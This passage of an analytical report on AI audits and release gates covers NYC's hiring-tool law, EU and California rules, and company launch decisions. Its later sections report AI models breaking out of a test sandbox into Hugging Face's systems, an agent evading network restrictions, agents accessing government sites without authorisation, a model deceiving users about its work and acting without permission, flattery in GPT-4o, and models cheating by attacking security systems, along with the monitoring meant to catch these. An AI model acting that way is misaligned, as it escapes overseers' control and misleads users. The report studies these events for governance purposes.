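Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) raises a more serious doubt about the target itself, arguing that Meta could meet it by "leveling down". Suppose half of a housing ad's audience are women, and the ad appears 600 times to men and 400 times to women, a variance of 10%. If Meta cuts the men's views to 400, the variance falls to zero, but no additional women see the ad. The target also counts views instead of people, so ten views by one woman count the same as one view by each of ten women.

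For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the three researchers from the 2021 study and a fourth colleague tested the new system by buying Facebook ads as ordinary customers. They found that it reduced variance but raised what advertisers paid for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. This is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described, and Guidehouse could not have found it by checking whether Meta had met its targets.

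Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The latest of the five reports on the Justice Department's case page, which was last updated in January 2025, covers the period up to August 2024. Whether Meta has kept delivery as even since then is unconfirmed. Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but Guidehouse checked only housing ads.

### Why publicity worked better on one product

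Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that *Gender Shades* named several competitors at once. If one company fixed its product, the others would look worse by comparison, and customers could choose between them. The fix also made the software more accurate, which is a selling point. In-house ethics staff had also found that product teams more readily fix an ethical problem if it is also a defect.

Facebook had less to gain from making ad delivery more even. Its algorithm shows ads to the people it predicts will respond, so evening out delivery may mean overriding the predictions that advertisers pay for. This is probably why Facebook changed delivery only after a lawsuit and not from embarrassment alone, although two cases can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in the companies' managers.

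Birhane and colleagues looked for such patterns across a much larger set of audits. Academic audits tended to produce the most visible changes when they publicly named their target and journalists, activists or regulators then took them up. But most academic auditors did not press for action. Among studies auditing a product, model or algorithm, only 14% used the word "accountability" in their abstracts.

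Journalists had the greatest impact of the groups the review examined. Their investigations helped end a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients and, according to the review, helped inspire the Facebook settlement. Campaigners often got results through the courts. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped stop an algorithm that sorted visa applications and another that set school exam grades. The effects of audits by consultancies were mostly unclear, partly because little of that work is public.

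The review found that specific audits were more effective than vague ones. An auditor who names the product, the fault and the remedy gives campaigners something to demand and makes it harder for the company to reply with a general promise. An audit's goal, design and communication seemed to matter more than its timing or whether the auditor worked for the company. Auditors may find these lessons hard to apply with existing software. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 auditing tools and found far fewer for communicating results or pressing for changes than for evaluating systems and managing standards.

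These patterns may partly reflect which audits people hear about. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings systematically for academic audits, but they picked examples for audits done outside universities, including "two of the most prominent outlets" in journalism. Organisations often become prominent because their investigations had results. Some of the evidence also came from the websites of the organisations themselves, who have little reason to list their failures.

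Suppose journalists and campaigners carry out 100 audits and ten of them change a product. If the public hears about all ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, the success rate among well-known audits will be 53% (10 of 19), although the true rate is 10%.

*Gender Shades* is open to the same objection. It was already famous when the researchers studied its effects, and Buolamwini was an author of both the audit and the follow-up study. The error rates are still good evidence that three products changed, but they are weak evidence of what happens after an audit that gets little attention.

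## Audits and assessments required by law

A law requiring every company in an industry to commission an audit and publish the result would let researchers count the audits that changed nothing as well as the famous ones that worked. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion tools, seemed to offer this opportunity in July 2023, when the city became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The European Union and California have introduced audits, assessments and disclosure requirements for other kinds of AI.

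### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

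The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method depends on the tool. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

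The median can hide a serious problem. Suppose a tool scores 500 candidates from each of two groups, and 260 people in group A and 240 in group B score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, so the impact ratio is:

0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92

The employer then interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. Among all the candidates, 14% of group A and 6% of group B get an interview, and the ratio for interviews is:

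0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43

The employer could publish the 0.92 and comply with the law.

An employer with a poor result only has to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to repair a biased tool or stop using it, as Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work*. Under the city's law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 can post that figure and keep using the tool.

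The law relies on publicity instead. Candidates could avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would choose fairer tools to avoid embarrassing figures. But publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a federal discrimination case. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it safer to break the city's law than to obey it. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines on inadvertent discrimination, employers may have less to fear from posting a low ratio, but also less reason to raise it.

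### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Most of the 391 employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships.

"Null Compliance: NYC Local Law 144 and the Challenges of Algorithm Accountability" found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

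The study can't establish how many of the roughly 95% of employers that posted no audit broke the law. An employer has nothing to post if it doesn't use an automated hiring tool, or if its tool falls outside the city's definition, which depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output. Suppose two companies buy the same software. A company that ranks candidates mainly by the software's score needs an audit, while one that gives the score no more weight than an interview doesn't. Outsiders can't check how much weight the second company's recruiters actually give the score.

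Other explanations would mean that the employer was breaking the law. It might not know about the law, might be using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or might be keeping a completed audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have posted one. The researchers also asked the employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

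Lobbying partly shaped the definition. Groves and colleagues read the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that software vendors wanted a narrow definition. Civil society groups warned in their comments that the words "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves, but the city kept the phrase.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80.

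This looks very different from the result in *Null Compliance*, where only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.80. Part of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, independently of the others, the chance that a report with 30 ratios contained at least one would be:

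1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

Ratios within a report aren't really independent, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows that both studies could be right, and that a reader who saw only one of the numbers could misjudge how biased the tools are.

The published audits also probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Auditors told researchers that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. It didn't reply when Wright and colleagues contacted it, so it's unclear whether it was hiding the result or had stopped using the tool.

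Many of the audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. The city lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit might include hardly any data on its own candidates. Auditors can also use test data if there isn't enough real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator instead of the tool, so those audits couldn't detect bias in the tool.

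Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some candidates had not stated their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between:

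s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

If 80 of a group's 200 known applicants are selected, its reported selection rate is 40%. But if another 100 applicants are of unknown background, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. With a rate of 45% for the most successful group, the reported impact ratio would be 0.89, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33.

Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check this way might be below 0.80. That case assumes that all the applicants whose backgrounds were unknown belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

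Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 had an identifiable successor in 2024, even though yearly audits should at least provide the repeated measurements that researchers lacked for most other products. Some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Some new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the previous ones. The reports often didn't identify the version of the tool, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the product changed or because the candidates were different.

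### What the auditors say

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. One described it as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

Getting data was one of the auditors' biggest difficulties. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the data and doesn't have to share it. Some auditors had to negotiate around non-disclosure agreements. One auditor's client had no records of candidates' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of Americans are. Another auditor said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results".

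*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes such difficulties to how much the city's rules leave to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

The auditors also disagreed about whether they could advise a client on fixing its tool and remain independent. According to the interviews, some employers had used their own staff, reasoning that another department counted as independent. The Gujarat trial gives a reason to take the stricter view of independence. But advice may also lead employers to change their tools, and a report that contains only ratios doesn't help the employer improve them.

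One auditor said that clients who saw a bad result went through something like the stages of grief. They first insisted they had sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Other auditors used the law to sell wider responsible-AI work, and one told clients, "This is your golden opportunity to change things in your organization." These accounts suggest that some audits led to useful discussions, but Groves and colleagues don't report how many led to a different tool. They conclude that the law has failed to protect job applicants.

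### Employers that stopped using the tools

The clearest product decisions came from employers that avoided the audit. One told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it had chosen not to use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law.

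In these cases the audit requirement, rather than any audit finding, seems to have changed the decision. An employer might drop a tool because it suspects the tool is biased, because audits are expensive, or because its lawyers don't want to publish the figures. The last two reasons could lead it to drop a fair tool as easily as an unfair one. Candidates would then depend on human recruiters, whose impact ratios the city doesn't require anyone to publish.

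Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to have an effect by making employers stop and discuss whether they need these tools. Mökander and Floridi similarly argue that audits work by prompting deliberation, but the evidence here consists of a few employers' statements.

### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called this enforcement "ineffective".

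The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received few complaints partly because they were hard to make.

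The department had also examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

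All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the department checked only employers that had made some effort to comply. Even a perfect review would have missed employers that had posted nothing.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look for violations without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied on complaints made through a faulty hotline, so it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement.

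Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making as an area of scrutiny and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but employers still wouldn't have to fix a tool with a low ratio unless the council also changed the law.

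### The EU's Digital Services Act

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2024. These are services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The EU also requires the companies that run them to respond to their auditors.

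Under Article 37 of the Act, the platform hires and pays the auditor and must provide access to its data and premises. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks its services pose to users and society and taking measures to reduce them. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable.

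The platform then has one month to adopt a written implementation report. For each recommendation it rejects, it must explain why and describe anything it will do instead. It must later publish the audit and the implementation report, though it can remove confidential information. Auditors can't have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year, and their fee can't depend on the result. Some arrangements that New York's auditors described would therefore break the European rules.

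Unlike New York's audits, these published replies record what a company says it will do about each finding, so they could be used to study whether findings lead to changes. A researcher could list the negative findings, mark which ones the platform promised to act on, and look for the same findings in the following year's audit. The number of negative findings that have led to a stated change is unconfirmed, as is the number of those changes that lasted into the next round.

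Anyone making this count would have to allow for timing. A platform may reply after the next audit year has begun, so an auditor could repeat a finding because the fix came late, not because the platform ignored it. A negative finding could also disappear without any change to the product if the platform hires a different auditor who interprets a vague duty more generously.

A platform can also comply with Article 37 by giving a good explanation for doing nothing. The European Commission can investigate a platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but a negative audit doesn't automatically lead to a fine. The platform's written reply therefore gives the Commission a useful record but doesn't guarantee that the product will change.

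### Conformity assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before sale instead of a yearly audit. A company that develops a "high-risk" system, a category that includes most hiring tools, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

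The developer of a hiring tool does this assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some other systems, including many medical devices and some biometric systems. The Act requires developers to look for bias in their data and deal with it, but it sets no minimum impact ratio. So the developer of a tool with a ratio of 0.70 would have to decide whether the tool was good enough to sell, knowing that a national regulator might later disagree.

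Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin for hiring tools in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the duties would have applied for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to tell whether they change what companies release.

### OpenAI and California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

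OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to assigning every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Each tier has specific safeguards.

In a September analysis, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Without the tiers, outsiders can't tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised for each model.

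OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This answer is stronger for cyberattacks, because OpenAI did assess Astra's ability to carry them out and gave it the highest rating, "critical". But the Midas Project says the older document has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI could not have met its promise on that risk just by using a different scale.

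The dispute is over whether OpenAI published the assessments it had promised, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI would have delayed or restricted any of the three models if it had assigned the tiers. But it shows how a law can let outsiders hold a company to criteria the company wrote itself. As Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, put it, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that expects to be held to every promise may make fewer promises, or vaguer ones.

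### The four laws compared

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU AI Act, for hiring tools | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The employer | The platform | Nobody; the developer assesses itself | Nobody; the law requires no audit |
| Is there a threshold? | No | Legal duties, mostly without numbers | Legal requirements, without a minimum impact ratio | Only what the company's framework contains |
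| Must the company respond to a bad result? | No, beyond publishing it | Yes, in writing, but it can refuse with reasons | Yes, by meeting the requirements before sale | Only as its framework promises |
| Who enforces the law? | A city department | Mainly the European Commission | National regulators | California's attorney general |

All four laws leave the choice of auditor to the company, whereas the central reform in the Gujarat trial was to take that choice away. The laws also set no numerical limit on bias, unlike the Facebook settlement, whose limit Meta met. Without such a limit, a company and its regulator can disagree indefinitely about whether a result is bad enough to require a change.

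New York City could test a stronger version of its law fairly cheaply by keeping a public register of every audit, including old ones, and requiring employers with a ratio below 0.80 to explain in writing what they will do. Researchers could then compare employers just below 0.80 with those just above it. If those below changed their tools more often in the following year, the requirement to explain would be a likely reason, provided that employers hadn't adjusted their figures to reach 0.80.

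## Release gates inside companies

The laws in New York City, the European Union and California mostly leave launch decisions to the company. Whether an audit finding stops a flawed product therefore depends heavily on the company's release gate. Companies have used these gates to refuse, delay and narrow products. They have also approved products that caused trouble within days, and Microsoft once ran a public test without going through its gate.

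### How a gate works

If the invented company with the hiring tool sets up a gate, it first has to decide what triggers a review. If every product that helps decide who gets a job needs one, the hiring tool qualifies. If product teams judge for themselves whether a product is risky, the team could describe the tool as a way of sorting CVs and skip the review. The company also has to decide whether updates trigger a review, because a gate that applied only to new products would not have caught the update that lowered the tool's impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.71.

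The reviewers then need evidence by a fixed date, such as the impact ratio, the data behind it and the results of tests designed to make the tool fail. Someone has to sign the approval, preferably a named person who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. The company should decide in advance who can overrule that person and whether written reasons are required. If the head of product can overrule a reviewer by phone, there will be no record that they disagreed.

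The most important rule may be whether a product can launch on its planned date if reviewers haven't finished with it. Suppose reviewers can handle 10 products a week and product teams submit 12. If products have to wait for approval, the queue grows by two a week, and after 20 weeks it contains 40 products, or four weeks of work. Product managers will complain, with some justification, that reviewers are holding up harmless products. If products can launch on schedule without approval, one in six launches without a review.

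In an advisory review, reviewers give an opinion and the product team decides. In a blocking review, the product can't launch without the reviewers' approval. Five of the eight algorithm review boards that Hadley and colleagues studied had the power to decide. An advisory review can still be effective if managers usually follow the advice, and a blocking review is pointless if the board never refuses anything.

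At some companies, reviewers can only advise, but they are part of a process that can stop a launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling the most severe risks from its models, works this way. In the April 2025 version, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

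### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Companies that build the most capable AI models use their release gates to test for dangerous capabilities as well as ethical criteria such as honesty. A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not it would do it in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in November, has sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and one on a form of deception.

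OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a goal.

A company is more likely to stop a product at a capability gate if the product is good at its job. A hiring tool that treats some applicants worse than others fails an ethics test, and fixing it might also make it a better tool. But a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous for the same reason it is valuable to customers. In-house ethics staff often argue that fixing a problem will improve the product, and that argument is much weaker at a capability gate.

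### Refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM

In September 2021, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described several decisions that technology companies had not made public. Google's cloud division had considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion, an internal committee turned the project down because the system might reproduce biases about race and gender. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, fearing that they would be culturally insensitive. IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system.

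Microsoft restricted a product instead of blocking it. Its software could imitate a person's voice from recordings, which could help people who had lost their speech but also help someone fake a politician's words. The company approved it only for certain customers and uses, and required the consent of the person whose voice the software copied.

These are clear examples of a review changing a product decision. The accounts came largely from the people who led AI ethics at the three companies, and they had an interest in showing that their committees had real power. However, the companies also had commercial reasons not to discuss refused business. The lending project and the IBM request were also proposals from single clients. Turning down a proposal is easier than canceling a finished product that a large team has spent two years building.

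Microsoft reviewed its voice software through its "sensitive uses" process. Staff must report a project if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A hiring tool would qualify because it affects life opportunities. A central team then reviews the project and can set conditions, and executives consider the hardest cases.

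Microsoft has reported receiving hundreds of these cases, but its latest annual count is unconfirmed. As with the algorithm review boards, a count of cases would not show how many products the process changed.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong.

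The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had no scores to support their doubts. The company launched the update because of the good test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. It also said that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. If so, the trial was a poor check, because users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a trial.

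In this case, people inside OpenAI noticed the problem before launch and said so, but the company gave more weight to evidence that favoured launching. OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions.

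### An unapproved test and a bad approval

Even a good review can't help if a company doesn't wait for it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

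Microsoft described the tests as small. Many release gates could miss small tests, because engineers often regard a trial with a few thousand users as research rather than a launch, even though those people are already using the product.

Reviewers at Meta failed to stop rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the internal document containing the rules had been approved by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

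The approval may have made the problem harder to correct. An engineer uneasy about such a conversation could have checked the rules and found that senior people had allowed it. Requiring several people to sign off also offers less protection than it seems to if each assumes that someone else has read the difficult pages.

A few months earlier, NPR had reported that Meta planned to automate many of the risk reviews that its staff carried out before product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, along with a list of requirements. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. Automation would shorten the queue and free reviewers for difficult cases. But the automated decisions depend on the product team's answers, which will leave out any risk the team hasn't noticed.

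### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack into software, the models broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. The tests were also meant to help decide which safeguards OpenAI's products needed. A launch gate could not have prevented the harm, because it happened during the testing that was supposed to inform the gate.

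OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

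On August 7, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for all work on the model. A significant number of Astra training runs and tests were still on hold on August 18 because they didn't yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading AI developer slowing a model specifically over cyberattacks.

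The effects of the incident and the test result are difficult to separate. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that the two together had added urgency to its work. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but wrote in its September post that it paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The incident seems to explain the two-week pause, while the finding about Astra better explains why OpenAI delayed that model. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have delayed Astra as long without the July break-in.

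The Preparedness Framework gives at least some reason to trust the test. Fortune notes that OpenAI had already committed to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, to allow time to work out further safeguards. The company had named the finding and the response before it knew which product they would affect. But it still had to decide which safeguards would be enough while a valuable product was waiting.

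OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. Staff had noticed some of the agents' forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. When the company's monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unresolved doubts are therefore enough to stop work under this rule, although they weren't enough to delay the launch of GPT-4o.

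### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came out on September 3, 27 days after the preliminary finding. OpenAI's posts don't give the original launch date, so the length of the delay is unclear.

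OpenAI narrowed Astra's release as well as delaying it. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and a wider programme for people who defend computer systems was to follow. Anthropic had made a similar choice in June, when it released a safer version of its own most cyber-capable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

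OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its decision. In tests where someone tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which models faced extremely hard or impossible tasks and had a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra attempted it in none.

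A perfect score is less reassuring without the number of tests, which OpenAI's post doesn't give. If a model misbehaved in 3% of cases, the chance that it would get through 100 independent tests without being caught once would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A hundred tests without a failure would be good evidence that the true failure rate is below about 3%, but customers may give a popular model millions of tasks. Testing can't give a company certainty, so OpenAI also added a monitor that stops suspicious actions after release.

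The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided what counted as sufficient. A refusal rate of 91.5% might be enough if other safeguards catch most of the remaining requests, or far too low if a determined attacker can keep trying. The published results show a large improvement over the previous model, but they don't show the minimum OpenAI would have accepted.

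### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped some of its work again in late September, pausing training, testing and tool use for its newest models after an incident on September 20. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reported for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV that an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the training run. The August rule allows 30 minutes, but it covers only the most serious alerts, and OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the earlier ones.

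On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) gives the reasons in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, since it didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

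OpenAI held back a model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont's Associated Press report calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release and would concentrate on making future models safer. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes a decision not to release it. OpenAI published the safety report for the next version, GPT-6.2, on November 17, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents that version as the company's new model for the hardest projects.

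This is one of the clearest public examples of an internal test leading a company to withhold an AI product. Researchers found specific faults and raised them before launch, and the company gave them as its reason for not launching. The faults were ethical ones, dishonesty and exceeding permission, rather than a dangerous new ability. OpenAI had said 17 months earlier, after the GPT-4o episode, that deception could block a launch.

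OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Withholding the model may also have done OpenAI relatively little harm, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and better models were on the way. A company in that position might skip a disappointing version it would have launched if a competitor had been ahead.

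| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and rising capabilities | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned training run | The same | It restarted the run on August 28 |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | A possible Critical rating for cybersecurity | It released Astra on September 3 with restrictions |
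| Training, testing and tool use for its newest models, in late September | Agents that exceeded their limits | It promised to resume only with additional safeguards |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and more unauthorised action | It withheld the model and moved on to GPT-6.2 |

### Who made the decisions

In its posts about the August pauses, OpenAI uses "we" and doesn't name the person or committee that made the decisions. Jain explained the September decision in public but may not have made it. Anyone who wants to copy the process would need to know whether the safety team stopped GPT-6.1 Astra on its own authority or needed the chief executive's agreement, which a different chief executive, or the same one in a worse financial quarter, might not give.

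Two researchers commented on the September decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed it but said that outsiders need a way to find out how companies reach such decisions, and that this shouldn't be purely voluntary. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. Baronchelli added that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

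The day after OpenAI's announcement, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Vellante (2026) in *The AI control gap*, it includes outside assessment, as well as oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. A board committee could make it harder for an executive to overrule a safety team quietly. But Vellante points out that the accord doesn't create a public authority that can demand access or penalise a company for ignoring an assessor's findings.

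### Launch pressure and weaker promises

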